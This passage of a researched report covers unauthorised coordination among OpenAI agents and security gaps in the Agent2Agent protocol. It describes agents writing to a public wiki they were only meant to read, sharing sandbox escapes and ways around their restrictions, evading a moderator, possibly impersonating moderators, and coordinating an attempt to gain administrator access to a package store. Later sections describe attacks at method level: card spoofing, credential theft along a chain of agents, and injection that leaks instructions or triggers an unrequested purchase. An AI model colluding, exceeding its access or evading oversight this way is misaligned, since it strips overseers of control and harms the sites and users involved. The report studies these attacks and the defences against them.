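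The signing scheme outlasted many of the agents that started it. After 13 July, a new group of agents found the board and sent many more signed messages. When OpenAI shut down the communication on 20 July, it disabled 311 repositories (sections of the store) that agents had used for messages.

### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, four researchers reported that agents had also used a board on the public internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, mostly on DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received only 20 edits in a decade of ordinary use. The agents were answering timed questions that required online research. They were supposed to be able to read websites but not change them, but on 24 May they found a way to write to the wiki. By mid-June they were using it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

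Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 names among the posts, or about five posts per name. The number of agents could be quite different, since an agent could use several names and several agents could share one. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, according to Fortune (2026), but anyone could have chosen such a name. The pattern of visits was better evidence of the agents' origin. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, except for a brief return in early July. OpenAI has since acknowledged the event and called it a misalignment incident, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026).

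On 19 June, the wiki's agents noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a notice that directed readers to one of these copies if the original vanished. Projects that left freenode in 2021 faced a similar problem.

The evidence about impersonation is weaker. The researchers write that agents impersonated the site's moderators. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports that the agents replaced the letter "e" in a moderator's username with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Lookalike domains in email use the same trick. Ars Technica says only that the posts shared possible ways to impersonate moderators. None of these accounts shows that the false name gave anyone a moderator's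 powers.

The wiki's openness created work for its moderator. Business Today (2026), drawing on reporting by Reuters, says the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. Requiring an approved account would have made the agents' work harder, but it would also have stopped strangers from correcting a page without asking first.

The researchers could see only what the agents posted, not their reasoning. They think these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. Volunteers have since looked for more boards and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this is unconfirmed, and for most of the new sites nobody has identified the company behind the agents.

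### Is communication between agents a problem in itself?

OpenAI argues that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. It trains its models to divide work among a few helper agents and exchange information through an official tool. In its view, the problem began when agents with unrelated tasks started to communicate through channels it had not provided. It suspects the agents were applying what they had learned from using the official tool.

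OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model to see how this developed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted messages could have missed the change. OpenAI now plans to train agents to resist manipulation over unverified channels. It also plans to set rules for when staff must respond to unauthorised coordination.

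Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, is more worried about the communication itself. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more capable agents to find more ways to communicate, and warns that this could make it easier for them to develop goals of their own. The July board gives some support to this concern. Agents came to treat the board as an authority, and some reported problems to it when they could have looked for a way to alert a person. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

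These positions are compatible. An AI travel agent and a hotel's agent have to talk to each other to do their jobs, so a ban on communication would make them useless. But an official channel is safer only if someone can see who is using it and stop them, and if agents can't easily open another channel.

### Did signatures make the collusion more effective?

Signatures can't have helped with most of the attack on Hugging Face. It accelerated on 11 July, and many of its coordinators had stopped running by early on 12 July, more than a day before the first key appeared. The agents had already organised hundreds of participants using names that anyone could copy.

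The case is less clear for the work on 13 July, when CDA23 was coordinating an attempt to take over the package store. According to OpenAI, the agents had a method ready at 03:06 but were waiting for another agent's signal. The first key appeared at 07:33, and the agents obtained administrator access at 08:46. The investigators believe that CDA23 introduced signatures largely so that agents could prove who they were when they gave HOLD, GO or VETO orders. Signatures may therefore have made other agents more willing to act on a signal, or stopped one from acting too early. But the agents had found their method without signatures, and nobody has compared similar groups that did and didn't use them.

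Signatures could also have protected the agents from OpenAI. Before 13 July, its staff could have posted a STOP under PHASEONE[big]'s name, and some agents would probably have obeyed. Researchers used a similar weakness against the Storm botnet when they flooded it with false entries. Agents that required signed orders would have ignored a false STOP. OpenAI didn't act against the July board until 19 July, so no one tested this.

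The same signatures would have helped investigators, because they link every order to one key even if the signer changes its handle. Investigators could already trace most messages from the transcripts, but on an open network, where nobody has everyone's transcripts, a signature might be the only way to connect an agent's orders. It would show who was responsible only if someone had tied the key to a principal, and CDA23 had made its own key.

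## The Agent2Agent protocol: what it authenticates and what it leaves open

The agents on OpenAI's boards invented their names, mailboxes and signatures as they went along. Agent2Agent (A2A) gives agents from different companies a ready-made way to find each other, log in and hand over work. It can show which domain an agent is at and check that a client has logged in. It has no field to identify the person behind a request and no way to check that an agent can do what it advertises.

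Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. On 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also looks after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to its tools.

It is hard to tell how much companies use A2A. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. But backing a protocol takes little effort, and Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connect agents to each other on purpose.

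### One booking from start to finish

Suppose Alice's agent wants to book a room through a hotel's agent at example.com:

1. Alice's agent downloads the hotel's agent card from `https://example.com/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card gives the agent's name, skills and address, and usually how to log in.
2. If the card has a signature, Alice's agent gets the matching public key and checks it.
3. Alice's agent logs in by a method the card lists, and sends its credentials with every request.
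4. It sends a message asking for a room for two nights. The hotel's agent either replies at once or opens a task, which has an ID and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed".
5. Alice's agent checks the status from time to time, keeps a connection open for updates, or leaves an address for notifications. The finished booking arrives as an "artifact", A2A's word for what a task produces.

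The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* separates what developers must do from what they should or may do:

| Step | Required | Recommended or optional | Not defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the card | A card with a name, skills and address; an encrypted connection in production | Checking the server's certificate; naming the company behind the agent | A standard registry; proof that the skills are real |
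| Check the signature | Rejecting expired or revoked keys | Signing the card; checking the signature | Whose keys to trust; how to learn that a key is revoked |
| Log in | The server checks every request against the login rules it has declared | Declaring any login rules | How a stranger gets credentials |
| Open a task | The server checks that the client may do what it asks | Rate limits; spotting duplicate messages | The identity of the human asker; signatures on messages |
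| Receive results | The server shows a task only to clients allowed to see it | Notifications; live updates | Whether the result is true |

A2A protects its main control message, the request to cancel a task, by requiring the server to check that the client has rights over that task. Mallory therefore can't cancel Alice's booking just by learning its ID. By contrast, anyone could post a STOP message on OpenAI's boards under any name.

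The login step is less complete, because A2A leaves the client to get its credentials "out-of-band", meaning outside the protocol. The specification's sample card, for a route-planning agent, offers login through Google. If the hotel did the same, its agent could deal with a stranger who has a Google account, but Google would decide who could log in. If the hotel issued its own keys, Alice or her agent would first have to sign up with the hotel.

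### What a signature on a card proves

Two programs can write the same card with its fields in different orders, which would change the hash. A2A therefore requires both sides to put the card into a standard form before they sign or check it. They leave out the signature itself and certain default values, sort the fields alphabetically and remove unnecessary spaces. The signature covers everything left, so changing the hotel's address would make the signature invalid.

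The signature's header identifies the key and may include a web address for downloading it. This creates a problem like the one with CDA23's key. Mallory could copy the hotel's card, replace the hotel's address with his own, sign the result and point the header to his own key, and the signature would be valid. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that signing protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish the signer's identity, so the client must decide separately whether it trusts the organisation behind the key.

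If Alice's agent already knows the hotel's domain and downloads the card from there, the domain's certificate shows where the card came from, so the signature adds little. Signatures matter more when the card comes from a registry or another agent. Alice's agent then needs a key it already trusts, or a rule that the key must come from the hotel's own domain. A2A allows clients to keep a list of trusted keys but doesn't require it. The agent framework AG2 lets developers supply their own check, which the client applies to every card it receives, according to AG2's *card signing* page.

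A2A forbids using revoked keys, but its signature rules include no way to announce that a key is revoked. The hotel could remove a stolen key from its website, but a client with its own copy might not notice. The signature header also doesn't need a date, so an old card remains valid as long as its key does. Mallory could republish an old card that lists an address the hotel has since given up. Usenet administrators faced the same problem with old signed commands.

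Signing agent cards is optional, so the practice could spread as slowly as email authentication did before large providers required it. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, documentation for a website-auditing product, describes unsigned cards as fine. The product also checks whether a card is signed with a published test key. Anyone can download the private half of such a key, so the signature doesn't prove who signed the card.

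### Who is asking?

Eon, which runs a cloud data platform, described its use of A2A in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Its assistant answers questions about a customer's business and passes some of them to specialist agents. About twenty specialists run inside the same program as the assistant. Eon used A2A for three others that had to run separately, including a type of agent that customers could build themselves.

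Eon's answers depend on who asks. For instance, different teams can mean different things by "active customer". A2A has no standard place to name the person asking, so the remote agent would have seen only that the question came from Eon's assistant. Eon therefore put the person's identity in the context ID, which A2A uses to group the messages in a conversation.

This was safe because Eon controlled both ends. If the hotel's agent trusted names in context IDs from strangers, Mallory could write Alice's name there. Version 1.0 also advises clients not to make up their own context IDs unless they know how the server will handle them. Eon, which was still using version 0.3 in August 2026, wants a proper field for identifying the asker.

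Eon found a bigger gap in how A2A records where an answer came from. A second person couldn't check an answer with the information A2A carried, so Eon wrote an extension to add more. Eon would still choose A2A, mainly because a customer can add a new agent by entering its address and credentials, without changing Eon's code. Eon's assistant then decides which questions to send the new agent based on the agent's description of its own skills, so a dishonest agent could attract work by misdescribing them.

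### Eleven gaps in the rules

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks that remain possible when everyone follows the specification and uses every optional safeguard. Language models first turned version 1.0 of the specification into 929 statements. From these they built a map of 37 states an exchange can be in and 76 ways to move between them. The models then searched the map for harmful sequences of steps, and a second check rejected any sequence that broke a rule.

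This produced 15 findings, of which 11 were confirmed as gaps, a precision of 73.3%. One complete run cost $40.97. A model given the specification without the map proposed nine attacks in two runs, and each attack broke a rule that the model had overlooked.

One gap concerns the context IDs that Eon used. A task belongs to the client that opened it, but A2A doesn't specify who owns a context. If Mallory has a login and learns the ID of Alice's conversation, he can open his own task in it. The hotel's agent might then use Alice's earlier messages to answer him, or use his messages when it next answers Alice.

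This finding depends on how one reads the specification. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the mandatory access checks cover only tasks, but the specification introduces those checks as applying to "tasks and other resources", which a careful developer could take to include contexts. Mallory also needs the ID, which is hard to guess if it is long and random. An explicit rule would still help, since two developers could now read the text differently and both believe they had complied.

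A more serious gap appears when agents pass work along a chain. Suppose Alice's agent gives a trip to Mallory's booking agent, which passes part of it to the hotel's agent:

1. The hotel's agent needs access to Alice's loyalty account, so it pauses the task and asks for authorisation.
2. Mallory's agent passes the request back to Alice's agent, which shows it to her.
3. The request seems to come from her own agent. A2A gives her no way to check which agent started it or how many others handled it.
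4. If she sends a credential back along the chain, Mallory's agent can keep a copy and use it later.

The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, in a form that only this agent can use. But Alice can't follow that advice if she doesn't know which agent is asking. Lotfi and colleagues propose combining a signed token that names the original principal and each agent in the chain with credentials that work only for their intended recipient.

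Skills are the third example. An agent writes its own list of skills, and a signature shows only who published the list. Mallory's agent could claim to handle medical travel, then collect patients' records and return invented bookings without causing a protocol error. The proposed fix is to have an independent party sign a statement about the skill. The researchers acknowledge that this wouldn't prove the agent does the job properly on a given day.

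They also used software that checks logical rules to model these three gaps. Each attack was possible under the existing rules and impossible once they added their fix. They reported the context and chain problems to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee replied and is working with them on the specification.

### Six attacks on the official demos

A gap in the rules matters less if developers close it themselves. In *A2ASECBENCH*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't. The researchers built travel, healthcare and finance versions of the A2A project's sample code, in which a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. That code dates from 2025, before version 1.0 of the protocol.

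The six attacks were:

- Card spoofing: publishing near-copies of an honest agent's card.
- Capability cloaking: hiding functions that the card doesn't mention.
- Half-open flooding: starting many tasks that wait for an answer and never giving one.
- Cycle overflow: getting agents to pass a job round in a circle.
- Request forgery: getting an agent to fetch private data from its own network.
- Script injection: hiding code for the user's browser in a result.

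The researchers repeated four of the attacks with NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter from Nvidia, placed between the user and the system. The ranges cover the three domains.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open flooding | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | 100% | 66–73% |
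| Request forgery | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | 100% | 91–94% |

In the spoofing test, a model had to pick the genuine card from a set of 11. Picking at random would fail 91% of the time, and the several models tested did only slightly better on average. Grok 4 did best. A model is the wrong tool for this job if the only clue is a small difference in the text. If Alice's agent already knows the hotel's domain or key, ordinary software should make the comparison, as with lookalike email domains.

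Some of the perfect scores reflect an easy standard for success. Script injection counted as successful if a result with a harmless marker reached the client, whether or not a browser would have run it. Cloaking counted as successful if the system failed to notice the hidden functions. But the cloaked agent did lower the system's score on ordinary tasks, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel and by more in healthcare and finance.

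Sample code also has few defences because it is written to teach developers the protocol. The results are therefore weak evidence about a well-built commercial system, but they show what a developer who copies the samples would start with. Two of the attacks also match gaps that Lotfi and colleagues found in the specification, which sets no time limit on a task waiting for input and does not forbid circular delegation.

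The filter did best against request forgery, where a message contains a suspicious address. It did worse against flooding because each message in a flood can look harmless. To stop a flood, a server has to count each principal's unfinished tasks, which a filter that reads one message at a time can't do.

### A hostile agent with a valid login

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied what an agent can do after another agent has chosen to work with it. The researchers built a financial assistant that used A2A to get market news from a research assistant they had made malicious.

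In the first test, the research assistant replied to a request for news with a series of harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually revealing its instructions, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In the second, the research assistant slipped in extra instructions, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. Both times the research assistant also delivered the news, and an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only that final answer.

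Unit 42 reported no success rate for these two demonstrations and had not seen anyone use the method in a real attack. But the demonstrations show why a login can't solve the problem. The financial assistant had contacted the right agent over the right connection, so every identity check would have passed. A human fraudster can also build trust over several messages, but an agent can do it with thousands of partners at once and adapt to each reply.

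Unit 42's main recommendation is to require a person's approval for sensitive actions, through a part of the software that the model can't influence. A pop-up with the fixed wording "Buy 10 shares?" would have stopped the purchase. It wouldn't have stopped the leak, since the assistant revealed the information in conversation. To prevent leaks, Unit 42 suggests comparing each message with the purpose of the original request and ending the session if a message strays too far, though an attacker could still ask questions that seem relevant.

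### How much should the protocol do?

Unit 42 says it found no flaw in A2A itself and that any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation carries the same risk. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, which credits a coordination team from Google, likewise attributes the main risks to how developers implement and use A2A. The A2A specification treats agents as ordinary business applications, relies on established web security, and leaves each server to define its own access rules.

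There are good reasons for this. A bank and a hobbyist need different rules, and a strict protocol would exclude many of the people an open network is meant to admit. Li and colleagues also found that the attacks worked on systems that don't use A2A. Three of the six succeeded every time on agents built with the LangGraph toolkit. All six succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a rival to A2A.

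The argument is strongest for problems that one party can solve alone. The hotel can limit unfinished tasks, and Alice's agent can refuse to run code in a result. Similarly, Eon's developers added a check on every web address that customers entered, to prevent request forgery.

But no single company can fix the loss of identity along a chain of agents. If the hotel's agent adds Alice's name to a request in its own format, Mallory's agent can drop the name, and Alice's agent may not understand it. As Lotfi and colleagues argue, every participant has to enforce a rule for passing on identity, so the rule belongs in the protocol. A2A's extensions offer a compromise. An agent can mark an extension as required and refuse clients that don't support it, though the first companies to do this would lose customers.

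### What a request costs each side

A short request can cause a lot of work. Suppose a 50-token message asks the hotel's agent for the best deal on any weekend next year, and the agent makes 40 model calls of 5,000 tokens each to find it:

tokens processed = 40 × 5,000 = 200,000, or 4,000 times the length of the request

cost at 40 cents per million tokens = $0.08

Ten thousand such requests would cost the hotel $800, but a simple script could send them from a template for almost nothing. The script can also discard the answers, whereas a person would have to read them, which limits how many questions people ask.

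A2A recommends rate limits on all operations but sets no numbers. An attacker with many accounts can get around per-account limits. If the hotel's agent can handle 1,000 open tasks and allows five per account, Mallory needs 200 accounts to fill it. The hotel could instead limit tasks per principal, as Li and colleagues suggest, but it would have to know which accounts belong to the same principal.

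The hotel could also charge for expensive requests or demand a refundable deposit. A2A doesn't handle payments, so this would need a separate protocol, and Google Cloud and PayPal are working on one. A puzzle like Hashcash's could at least slow down a flood of requests, and an A2A extension could carry it.

### Who would become the gatekeeper?

Most proposals for closing A2A's gaps add someone who vouches for agents. That gives the voucher power over who can take part:

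| Proposal | What it would show | Who would become the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The agent passed the registry's checks | The registry's operator |
| Identity from the hosting platform | The program behind the card is the one the platform started | Whoever runs the platform |
| Decentralised identifier | The same party still controls the name | Domain registrars, if the identifier relies on a domain |
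| Credential tied to a principal | A known person or company answers for the agent | The issuer of the credential |
| Signed statement about a skill | Someone else vouches for the agent's ability | The organisation that signs it |

A registry helps agents find partners by skill, and its operator can refuse dishonest ones. *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists central management and access control among the advantages, but notes that A2A prescribes no standard way to query a registry. Without one, a client written for one registry may not work with another, which would make it harder to leave a bad operator. ERC-8004's registries run on a blockchain without an operator, so nobody kept out the placeholders and fake reviews.

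Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points to a different weakness: nothing inherently ties a card to the program behind it. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes the company's remedy, in which the hosting platform gives each agent a cryptographic identity and checks it before trusting the agent's card. This suits a company that runs all its agents on one platform. But Alice's agent would benefit only if it trusted the hotel's platform too, and a few large cloud companies could end up vouching for most agents.

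ANP starts from decentralised identifiers. Each one points to a document containing the owner's public keys, so the owner can replace a key or move to another provider and keep the same identifier. ANP stores this document on a web domain, so its identifiers are less independent than the term suggests, because whoever takes over the domain can replace the keys, as with DKIM. The identifiers also offer no protection against Sybil attacks, since anyone can create as many as they like under one domain. They didn't protect ANP in Li and colleagues' tests either, where most of the attacks didn't depend on a false name.

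Credentials tied to a principal would do more against both Sybils and fraud, because a hotel could count all of Mallory's agents together and report him. In *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft for another agent protocol, a "governance platform" issues identities. One route to its highest tier requires the platform to check that the applicant controls a domain. Another records the identity in a public log, so outsiders could notice if the platform issued a false one. But Mallory can buy several domains. Requiring a passport or company registration instead would limit him more, but it would also let governments or identity-checking firms exclude people.

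In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2025), who work for Cloudflare and Amazon, propose a lighter scheme for bots that visit websites. A bot's operator would publish a card that states its identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. A website could then slow down a bot that exceeds its stated rate, without guessing what is normal for it. Anyone could publish a card without permission, so the decision to admit a bot would rest with websites and the companies that filter their traffic, of which Cloudflare is one of the largest.

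A credential doesn't have to reveal the principal's name to everyone. The issuer could give Alice's agent a different pseudonym for each hotel. Hotels then couldn't compare their records of her, though each could still limit her to five open tasks. But if the issuer stopped vouching for her, every hotel that required its credential would turn her agent away.
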